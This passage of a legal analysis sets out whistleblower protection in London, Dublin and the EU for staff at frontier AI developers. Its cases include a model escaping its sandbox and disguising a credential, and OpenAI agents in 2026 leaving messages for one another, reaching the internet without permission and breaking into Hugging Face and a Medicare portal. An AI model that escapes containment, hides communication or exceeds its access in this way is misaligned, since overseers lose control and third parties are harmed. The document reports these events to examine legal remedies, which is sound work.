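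She could also be wrong about the facts. She might have thought that a team in Paris was using the model to write code for customers when it was only running tests, or that the release was a month away when her managers had quietly cancelled it. A court would consider what she could have known at the time. She should keep her protection if she had seen the Paris team on a list of users or the release date on an internal calendar, but a rumour would not be enough.

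Reasonable doubt about whether the Act applies does not give her reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. She also needs to explain what the company failed to do. OpenAI's pause, new tests and monitor look much like the mitigation that Article 55 requires, so an engineer who reported the company just after the pause might have little evidence of a breach. In the invented case the managers refused to pause, which is stronger evidence. Her grounds would be stronger still if she knew that nobody had assessed the risk of the model escaping again.

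### Who is in danger

UK law can protect an engineer in London who discloses a danger to people, whether or not the company has released the model. But the engineer still needs good reason to think the model puts people in danger, which can be harder to find when only staff can use it.

A model that can give a beginner usable help with a biological weapon was the strongest case when the company was about to release it, but the danger depends on somebody wanting to misuse the model. If one person in ten million would try, a product with 500 million users would have about 50 such users, while a company with 2,000 employees would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of employing even one. These figures are invented, and a malicious employee might be unusually capable, but restricting access still removes most of the danger. The engineer would therefore have to show that a release was planned, or that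 security was so poor that outsiders would probably get the model. If neither is true, *Kraus* is a serious obstacle.

A cyber risk depends less on who can use the model. OpenAI's model got out of its sandbox without any malicious user, because it was trying to finish a task, and keeping customers away does not prevent that. But an unwanted post on GitHub endangers nobody's health. To rely on the danger ground, the engineer would need to know which systems the model could reach and how interference with those systems would affect people. She would have a good case if staff were using the model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network and it had already exceeded limits on what it could touch. She probably would not if it could reach only the company's test servers.

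A fear of losing control of the model is the hardest to fit within the danger ground. After *Kilraine*, "we are losing control of this model" is probably too vague to count as information. The engineer could fix that by describing the hour-long search for a way out and the disguised credential. Those facts tend to show that the model disobeys instructions, but she still has to connect the disobedience to somebody getting hurt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A tribunal would therefore find it hard to dismiss her fear as eccentric, but it could still find the risk small.

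The engineer in London may have a stronger case on the legal-duty ground, which can rest on foreign law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, they must also review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. If the engineer reasonably believes that her American employer skipped the review, she can report this without showing that anyone is in danger.

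### The same engineer in three places

The table compares what the engineer could report about each risk if the company does not plan to release the model. Danger is a ground for reporting in London and Dublin. An AI Act breach can support a report in all three places, assuming the third country has extended its whistleblower law to cover the Act.

| Risk from internal use | Danger to health or safety | Breach of the AI Act |
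| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can help someone make a biological weapon | Doubtful, unless outsiders are likely to get the model | Possible, if the company did not assess or mitigate the risk |
| The model escapes its sandbox and enters other systems | Good if people's safety depends on those systems, otherwise weak | Possible, and stronger if the company ignored earlier escapes |
| Staff fear that they are losing control of the model | Weak without a specific way that people could get hurt | Possible, because systemic risk includes loss of control |

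In London, the engineer's disclosure can qualify even if she says the company's use of the model is lawful, as long as she can identify a likely danger to people. She can also cite a suspected breach of SB 53 or the AI Act. Her argument under the AI Act would be much weaker if only staff in London and San Francisco used the model, so she should check whether staff in the EU use it too.

In Dublin, she can use the same danger ground, and Irish law also lets her rely on foreign legal obligations. Her own use of the model could help show that the company had put it into service in the EU. Irish law also helps her by presuming that a disclosure is protected. However, a vague fear of losing control of the model would not count as a danger to health in either London or Dublin.

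In a member state that has transposed only the Directive's minimum, she is protected only if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of Union law that the Directive covers. A breach of California law would not be enough, nor would excellent evidence that the model was about to hurt someone. Her report should cover the Article 55 duty, which staff in the EU use the model and for what, and any planned release. If she reports the same two incidents only as proof that the model is dangerous, whistleblower law may not prevent the company from dismissing her.

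## A model released without its safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model so far. It did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether any government had tested it. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no report because the release was "experimental", according to TIME. By then Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

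Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In the first version, Google wrote little about safety tests and promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon. On 28 April, it expanded the card to 17 pages and included the dangerous capability results.

On 29 August, 60 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other developers made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They had signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group PauseAI UK wrote to the head of Google DeepMind. They objected that Google had released the model without a safety report and would not tell journalists whether AISI had tested it. The letter calls this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

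Google rejected the accusation. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME, and added that AISI and other outside testers had checked the company's models, including Gemini 2.5 (also reported in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). However, Google told TIME that it gave AISI the model only after releasing it.

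### A broken promise as a legal obligation

If an employee in London had complained in early April 2025 that the company was breaking its Seoul commitments, and her managers had punished her for it, she would probably have relied first on the legal-duty ground.

It is unclear whether Google broke the commitments. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires "public transparency" about how a company assesses risks but sets no deadline for publishing test results. The commitments call for companies to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google did not clearly break them by giving AISI the model after release. The letter's best point concerns paragraph VIII, which calls for companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google did not provide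 that explanation for months. Google made a more specific pledge to the White House in July 2023, promising reports, including safety evaluations, on major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

Even a clear breach of either pledge would not by itself satisfy the legal-duty ground. The Seoul text calls its contents "voluntary commitments" and allows companies to change their approaches if they explain why. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not enough under *Eiger*, the broker's case. The barristers' chambers Littleton quotes the judge as saying that the worker need not identify the legal obligation in a "detailed or precise" way, but must have more than a belief that the conduct is wrong.

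The employee could argue that she honestly believed the commitments were legally binding. *Babula* protects reasonable mistakes about the law, although 11KBW, another barristers' chambers, suggests that *Eiger* may require courts to reassess *Babula*'s effect. An engineer who had heard managers describe the commitments as obligations might have a reasonable case, but a policy specialist who had read that they were "voluntary" would not.

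Consumer law offers a better argument. In both Britain and the EU, a company may be unlawfully misleading consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct it has told them it follows. But the commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. "Public transparency" is too vague to be a firm commitment, and few consumers choose a chatbot based on its safety report. The promise to explain the role of governments is easier to verify, so an employee who cited consumer law in her complaint might persuade a tribunal that her belief was reasonable, but she would be risking her job on an uncertain argument.

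### Missing evidence of safety

The London employee would therefore probably have to rely on the danger ground, but a missing report is poor evidence of danger, partly because late reports were common in 2025. TIME reported that OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and that xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August.

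Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of every 1,000 frontier models are dangerous, and that companies publish their safety reports late for 80% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones. Late reports would then cover 40 dangerous models and 380 safe ones, so just under 10% of the models with late reports would be dangerous. With the same share of dangerous models, late reports would have to be more than 19 times as common for dangerous models as for safe ones before a late report made danger more likely than not.

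Tribunals still apply the *Kraus* reading of "likely", as the Employment Tribunal did in *Mr F Ghimici vs Ryde House Homes Ltd*. An employee who knows only that the report is missing cannot say that the model probably endangers anyone, even though she cannot rule it out.

She would have a better case if she knew that nobody had done the tests, but that would depend on what people already knew about the company's models. Google explains in the May version of the model card that it sets "alert thresholds" well below the capability levels at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level, so its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. A company that skipped tests on a new model could use the same defence if the previous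 model had tested well below the dangerous level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although Google found that it did not reach the dangerous level itself. After that, Google could no longer use the same assumption to show that the next model would be safe in this respect. Missing tests are useful evidence when there is already some reason to expect danger. An employee who learned that a much more capable successor had gone on sale without cyber tests could therefore cite the earlier warning, the improvement since then, and the people an attack might hurt.

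An employee who had seen the Gemini 2.5 Pro results in early April could have disclosed the results themselves, which were not especially alarming. The March version solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in one set of cyber tests and 1 of the 13 in another. Google also found that the model helped a poorly resourced person seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons somewhat more than a search engine would, but did not consistently get them past the main obstacles.

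An employer could not defeat the employee's case just by pointing out that the model stayed below the company's dangerous level. Google's level for these weapons concerns a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, while the danger ground covers a threat to "any individual". But the employee would still have to explain how the model was likely to endanger somebody, and her case would be fairly weak on these results alone.

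She might also argue that the company was deliberately concealing evidence of danger. But Google had said publicly that a report was coming, and it published the detailed results within five weeks, which looks more like delay than concealment. The argument would be stronger if managers had told staff to keep an alarming result out of the report until the launch publicity was over.

### The same failure under the AI Act

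Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so Google has until 2 August 2027 to meet the AI Act's duties for it. An employee in Munich who complained about its late report would have no AI Act breach to rely on. She could hardly say that a breach in August 2027 was "very likely" when the company had already published its results and still had time to complete its records. She could try the consumer law argument, because the Directive's Annex includes the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, but it has the same weaknesses as in London.

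Suppose another company released a new model on 25 March 2026 and published its model card 22 days later, and an employee reported the delay in the autumn. The duties in Article 53 would have applied from the day of release. Calling the model "experimental" would not have postponed them, because the company had already supplied it to the public.

The AI Act does not generally require a company to publish a safety report. The company must give its technical documentation, including test results, to the AI Office only on request. It must also give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The main document that Article 53 requires it to publish is a summary of the training data. Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to send the AI Office a safety report by the time of release, with some room for delay, but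 to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The employee therefore needs to know whether the test results were missing from the company's own files or only from its website. If the files were complete and business customers had the information they needed, the late model card did not breach Article 53. If the test results were missing from the files, the company was probably in breach, even if the model was harmless. She would not need to show, or even believe, that anyone was in danger.

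She might not have access to the files. If she saw no report on the website and heard colleagues say nobody had written up the tests, she could have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Directive would then protect her even if the files turned out to be complete. A colleague who had helped compile those files could not reasonably suspect the same breach.

### Foreign duties in a London claim

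An employee in London can also rely on the AI Act, because the UK Act covers obligations under foreign law. If she reports that the files for the 2026 model leave out its test results, her disclosure can qualify under the legal-duty ground. The breach need not be her employer's, which could matter if she works for a British subsidiary but its American parent is the provider of the model.

The AI Act's limits also apply to the legal-duty ground. A complaint in 2026 about Gemini 2.5 Pro's documentation would fail in London for the same reason as in Munich, unless the employee was reasonably mistaken about the dates. The employee must also meet the UK Act's public-interest test. Missing test results for a model with millions of users should easily meet it, but a wrong release date in an internal document might not.

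California's SB 53 fits the complaint about Google better than the AI Act does, because it requires developers to publish. Since 1 January 2026, they have had to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. If a company did the same thing with a new model today, two of the parliamentarians' main complaints, about lateness and outside testing, would therefore concern legal duties.

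Section 43B(2) refers to the law of any "country or territory", and California makes and enforces its own statutes, so an employer would have a weak argument that California law falls outside the section because California is a state. The employer could argue more plausibly that SB 53 does not apply to the model. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and its definition of deployment excludes making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could say that an "experimental" release was for evaluation, which might work for a trial with a few hundred testers but would be hard to believe for a chatbot open to hundreds of millions of people.

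SB 53 came into force nine months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it does not make that release unlawful. It also would not help an employee in Munich who relied on the Directive, even if the disclosure concerned a newer model.

A London employee who relies on foreign law still has to choose a recipient that British law permits. Her employer is the safest choice. Section 43C of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* also lets her tell another company if she reasonably believes that the failure is mainly that company's conduct or legal responsibility. On that basis, an employee of the British subsidiary could tell the American parent.

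The AI Office and California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, are not prescribed persons in Britain. She can report to them under section 43G, which sets stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, she must not be seeking personal gain, and it must be reasonable in the circumstances to tell them. Normally she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expect her employer to punish her for doing so. If no prescribed person covers the subject, it is enough instead that she reasonably believes her employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence.

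A regulator that can act on the breach and keep the documents confidential is a much more reasonable choice than a newspaper. She would still be wise to tell her employer first and keep a copy of what she sent. Section 43H relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures, but an incomplete file would rarely qualify.

### Harmless paperwork failures and lawful dangers

The table compares London with an EU country that gives only the Directive's minimum protection and has extended it to the AI Act. It assumes the employee has good evidence and tells a permitted recipient.

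| What the employee reports | London | EU minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report late | Probably not covered without evidence of danger | Probably not covered |
| The files for a model released in 2026 leave out its test results, though the model seems harmless | Covered, as a breach of the AI Act | Covered, as a breach of the AI Act |
| The files for a model released in 2026 are complete, but the company published no safety report | Covered if SB 53 applies to the model | Probably not covered |
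| A model released in July 2025 gives beginners usable help with a biological weapon | Probably covered, as a danger to health or safety | Probably not covered until August 2027 |

There are good reasons to protect the employee who reports the incomplete files. A regulator can check whether test results are missing without first deciding how dangerous the model is, and it may need them to find a danger the employee has overlooked. The public did not learn that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a cyber alert threshold until Google released the detailed results. A worker who reports missing documents early may do more good than one who waits until she can prove somebody is in danger.

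But the EU test can give less protection to the employee with the more serious information. The model in the last row could help someone kill thousands of people, and the AI Act does not yet require the company to assess or mitigate that risk. If an employee reports the danger while saying that the company is acting lawfully, her employer could punish her without breaching the Directive, though it could not lawfully punish her colleague for reporting a missing appendix in the files of a harmless newer model.

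The employee with the more serious information may be able to avoid this problem if the company also sells a model with the same capability that it released after 2 August 2025. If Article 55 applies to the newer model, she should check whether the company has met its duties for that model and report any breach she reasonably suspects.

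## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of an Australian government agency and of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both times, some OpenAI staff knew something was wrong weeks before the company told anyone outside it. An employee who wanted to warn an authority sooner would have needed a legal ground for the disclosure and an authority able to receive it.

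### What happened and who knew

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models in July, with weaker safeguards than it applies to the models it sells. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems from 11 July. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained what OpenAI calls "limited private data". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

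That was quick once OpenAI knew, but there had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not understand what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

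The Australian intrusion happened first but took longer to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September and criticised the delay.

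The portal held only aggregated data, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

Suppose a security engineer in OpenAI's London or Dublin office read the internal record on 12 August, learned that nobody had told Australia, and did not want to wait. Suppose also that a colleague had seen the warning signs in May and wanted to alert an authority before anything worse happened.

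### Danger, crime and concealment in Britain

Neither intrusion is known to have hurt anybody. The Medicare incident involved some health statistics and a list of file names, so the engineer in London would struggle to argue that it endangered anyone's health in itself. She would have a stronger argument about future harm. The agent had found a way round the portal's refusals, and if OpenAI was still running similar agents with the same safeguards, one of them might enter a system on which patients' lives depend.

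Under the *Kraus* test, the number of intrusions an engineer knows about could matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that one intrusion in 200 reaches a system where interference puts people in danger, and that the intrusions are independent. The chance of at least one dangerous case would then be about 22% in 50 more intrusions and about 53% in 150. An engineer who has read only the Medicare record cannot say that danger is more probable than not. Someone who worked on OpenAI's whole review, which covered billions of test and training runs, might know of enough intrusions to say so.

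The colleague who saw the signs in May would have a weaker case, because she knew that agents had reached the internet but not that they would break into anything. Her report might still have done more good.

A person who breaks into a government computer usually commits a crime, so the engineer might rely on the criminal-offence ground. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic British offence if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit the offence, so a court would look at the intent of the people who ran it. They had asked for research into medical spending, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is right, nobody committed the offence when the agent entered the portal.

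Managers could commit an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 once they know what their agents do. English criminal law allows a jury to infer intent if a person knew that a result was virtually certain. A jury might therefore infer that managers intended an intrusion if they restarted an agent they knew had broken into outside systems on nearly every earlier run. If the chance of another intrusion were only 10%, the managers would be reckless at most, which is not enough for section 1.

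The British offence may not apply when a Californian company's agent enters an Australian server, but section 43B(2) lets the engineer rely on foreign criminal law instead. Relying on Australian law would not solve the problem of intent, because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access also requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised.

However, under *Babula* the engineer only needs a reasonable belief. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said in response to the Medicare incident that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones, Cyprus Mail reports. If an academic who studies such risks thinks first of the criminal law, a security engineer could reasonably do the same. An in-house lawyer who had read section 1 and knew that nobody meant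 the agent to break in would find it harder to show that their belief was reasonable.

Data protection law depends less on intent, but it applies only to personal data. Medicare's aggregated statistics are not personal data, but the private data from Hugging Face might be if they included names or account details. An organisation in the UK normally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner about a breach of personal data that it controls. That duty would fall on Hugging Face, and the law has no special rule for an intruder that learns of the breach afterwards and could warn the victim. The engineer could more plausibly report that OpenAI had kept people's data without a lawful reason after learning that its agents had taken them.

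California's SB 53 comes closer to covering what she wants to report, and she can rely on it in London under the legal-duty ground. It requires frontier developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare incident fits this definition poorly, but the Hugging Face agents evaded controls during a test of their hacking skills, so an engineer who had also seen evidence of deception might reasonably think that the rule applied to that incident.

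The concealment ground adds little. Keeping quiet about the Medicare intrusion does not qualify if the intrusion endangered nobody and broke no law. OpenAI's four weeks of silence look bad, but it was still reviewing a very large number of runs and did eventually tell Services Australia. The engineer would need evidence such as an instruction to delete the record to call the silence deliberate concealment with much confidence.

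### Serious incidents and other EU duties

The engineer in Dublin can rely on the same danger and criminal-offence grounds under Irish law, but she faces much the same difficulties because Ireland's hacking offence also requires intent. An EU directive requires member states to make hacking a crime, but the Whistleblower Directive's Annex does not list that directive, so to rely on EU law she has to identify something that OpenAI itself was required to do.

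The duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act to report serious incidents applies whether or not anyone intended the incident. But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights.

The last of these is the most promising. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in EU law, and this part of the definition, unlike the others, does not explicitly require the result to be serious. If the agents unlawfully obtained the personal data of even a few people in the EU from Hugging Face, the engineer could argue that OpenAI had to report it, but she could not make that argument about the Medicare statistics.

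The Code of Practice covers more than the definition does. It asks signatories such as OpenAI for a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Five days from 12 August would have been 17 August, more than three weeks before Australia heard anything. The engineer could cite that deadline, but OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the theft of some file names was not serious. Missing a deadline in the Code is also not in itself a breach of the AI Act.

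The models mainly responsible for both incidents were for internal use only, so OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 did not apply to them. In one part of the Hugging Face incident, however, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data from the platform. The argument is weaker there because OpenAI also sells that model.

A worker would probably do better to report a failure to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b) than a failure to file an incident report. She would need reasonable grounds to think that the company knew its agents were escaping and had not done enough to stop them, but she would not need to show that anyone lost data or came to harm. The colleague who saw the signs in May could have made this report in June, but because Article 87 did not yet apply, she would have had to rely on the British or Irish ground for breaches of legal obligations.

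The Directive has covered data protection law from the start, so a worker who reported unlawful copying of personal data in July did not need to rely on Article 87. It also covers NIS 2, the EU's main law on network security, which requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to protect their systems and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Those duties mostly concern an organisation's own systems, and OpenAI's agents did take control of one of its own research clusters. But it is unclear whether NIS 2 covers model developers, and even if it does, the Medicare intrusion would not obviously trigger the duty to give early warning.

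The table assumes that the employee reported to a permitted recipient before OpenAI went public, and that she had good evidence of the facts in the first column.

| What the employee reports | London or Dublin | EU minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In June: agents are reaching the internet without permission and the tests are continuing | Possible as a breach of the AI Act; danger is doubtful | Probably not covered before 2 August 2026 |
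| In July: agents have taken personal data from Hugging Face and the company is keeping them unlawfully | Covered, as a breach of data protection law | Covered, as a breach of data protection law |
| In August: an agent opened non-public Medicare statistics and nobody has told Australia | Doubtful, unless she reasonably believes that someone committed a crime or that people are in danger | Probably not covered, unless she reasonably suspects a failure to mitigate systemic risk |

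### Finding an authority in Britain

Section 43F of the Employment Rights Act lets a worker report to a prescribed person without telling her employer first. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the subjects for which the government has listed that body, and that her information and any allegation in it are "substantially true". The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says whistleblowers must make sure they choose the correct body.

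An AI worker may have no prescribed person to report to. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014), as it stood in April 2026, lists neither AISI nor the National Cyber Security Centre. With effect from 2 June, the government added the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security guards (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026), and CIISA, a standards body for film, television, music and theatre (CIISA, 2026). AISI does not appear to be among the additions.

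*Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, by Harris, Morris and colleagues, summarises their independent review for the government, which published it in 2025. They had already found no specific prescribed person for technology, and reported that workers had difficulty identifying the right body. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of the qualifying disclosures that prescribed persons received.

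Several listed bodies could receive part of the engineer's report. The Information Commissioner covers data protection and would be the right recipient if the Hugging Face data were personal, but not for the Medicare statistics. The order lists the National Crime Agency only for bribery and for compliance with laws on terrorism, money laundering and the proceeds of crime, so its listing does not cover hacking.

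The Health and Safety Executive and local councils share the enforcement of workplace safety, and both can receive disclosures about dangers to the public from people's work. Councils generally deal with offices, so a London borough is quite possibly the correct recipient for a warning that an AI agent might disrupt a hospital. The subject listed for councils is broad enough to include matters that "may affect" the public's health and safety. But council inspectors are unlikely to understand much of an AI agent's logs.

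An MP is probably a better choice. The order lists members of the House of Commons for "any matter specified in this column", meaning any subject for which it lists somebody else. The engineer could therefore take a danger to the public or a data protection breach to her MP, although a disclosure only about hacking might fall outside the list. An MP cannot inspect a company's servers, but can write to ministers and ask AISI to look into it.

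Section 43G's stricter conditions apply if the engineer herself tells AISI or Services Australia, which was in the best position to secure its own website. In most cases she would first have to raise the matter with her employer, and a written summary of the record that her managers already had should count. If they then did nothing, a tribunal could well find it reasonable for her to warn Services Australia, especially if she left out confidential details that the agency did not need. She might want to telephone as well, because OpenAI's own email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days, according to Information Age.

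The UK government is consulting on whether to drop the "substantially true" test for disclosures to prescribed persons, such as regulators, according to *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The test for telling a regulator would then match the test for telling an employer. This would help a worker who can see only her own company's side of an intrusion. An OpenAI employee, for example, might be able to tell from the company's logs which files an agent opened, but not what else was on the server or whether the agent had damaged it. Under the present test, she should report what the logs show and ask the regulator to find out the rest, because she could lose protection if she alleged that patient records had leaked without good reason to think it true.

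The change would be fairly modest, because the whistleblower would still need to reasonably believe that her information tends to show a danger or a breach. A regulator can dismiss a weak report after reading it, so a false report need not lead to the expensive investigation that employers may object to.

The consultation also asks how to help workers find the right prescribed person among more than 90. The government prefers an AI-assisted tool, but no tool can direct the engineer to a suitable body if none is on the list. Adding AISI to the list would help AI workers more. One objection is that AISI depends on the voluntary cooperation of developers, who might cooperate less if it also received complaints from their staff. That worry is reasonable, but AISI cannot test for an incident it has not heard about. If Parliament creates an AI regulator with legal powers, that regulator would not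 have to rely on voluntary cooperation.

### Irish authorities and the AI Office

Under Article 6(1) of the Directive, a worker who reports to a public authority must also have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. The same test applies even if she tells only her employer. If Britain dropped the words "substantially true", its test for telling a regulator would arguably be easier to meet than the EU's. Ireland uses the "substantially true" wording for disclosures to its own prescribed persons.

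Ireland's list has a similar gap. The *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026) added authorities for retirement savings, gambling and the maritime area in June, but none for AI. But Ireland also has a Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who can pass a report to a suitable authority or, as a last resort, deal with it if there is none. The engineer in Dublin therefore does not have to work out which regulator is responsible for a rogue AI agent. The British consultation mentions a similar forwarding body as an alternative to the AI-assisted tool.

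The AI Office is the obvious recipient for reports of a breach of Article 55, and it opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains that anyone with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors and shareholders, can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and stay anonymous while exchanging messages with the AI Office through a secure inbox.

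*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), adds that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Commission on the tool's policies but acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice. No software can always stop an employer from working out who made an anonymous report. If only six people at OpenAI had read the Medicare record, for example, the company could make a good guess at who had reported it. The Directive still protects someone who reports a breach anonymously if her employer later identifies her.

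The AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, to say within 14 working days whether the report falls within its competence, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the engineer had reported the Medicare incident on 12 August, she would have had an acknowledgement by 21 August and a decision on competence by 1 September, nine days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a report made at its start might not have been acknowledged until the attack was over. A report about the signs in May would have left much more time to act.

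Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies such as the AI Office on the same conditions as people who report to national authorities, but only for breaches within the Directive's scope. The tool is open to a much wider range of reports. According to AIWI, people can use it to report possible AI Act violations and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* gives the same description. If an engineer used the tool to report a danger that she knew to be lawful, her employer could dismiss her without breaching the Directive.

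The engineer in Dublin might argue that anyone who reads such an invitation on an official website can reasonably believe that the law protects those who accept it. A court might accept this as an honest mistake about the Directive's scope. But the Commission has linked protection to infringements of the AI Act, so she would be unwise to rely on this argument. If she has only a danger to report, she would be safer going to an Irish authority.

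People outside the EU can also use the tool. The AI Office promises them confidentiality, but EU law normally doesn't protect them against retaliation. This affects many of the people who know most about OpenAI's agents, because they work in San Francisco. AIWI notes that some Americans might be protected through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. That protection would not cover most reports about an escaped agent.

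The engineer in London is also outside the EU. Unless she has an EU employment contract, her protection for using the tool depends on the conditions in section 43G.

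## A former employee who warns the public

A worker whose employer or regulator doesn't act on her concerns may want to tell the public instead. Several people have done so after leaving frontier developers, usually without publishing any confidential documents. What they say mostly determines whether the law protects them and whether a company can enforce a promise to stay silent.

### Two warnings and the companies' replies

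In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it barred them for life from criticising the company and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

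Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents then suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms.

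OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released most of those staff from their promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). One former employee recalls in *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* that the ban on mentioning the promise still seemed to apply, and that it took an email to the company to get permission to discuss it.

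On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They also called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. This criticism is fair to the Directive but not to the UK Act.

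The signatories asked companies to make four promises. Companies would not use agreements or vested equity to punish criticism about risk. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

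OpenAI answered that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its safety committee. It has also published a policy on raising concerns, which it describes as covering AI safety, prohibiting retaliation and recognising employees' right to go to government agencies, though the agencies it names are all American. OpenAI also tells staff in the policy that if managers made a decision in good faith after proper debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", which would discourage the researcher whose managers released the bioweapon model.

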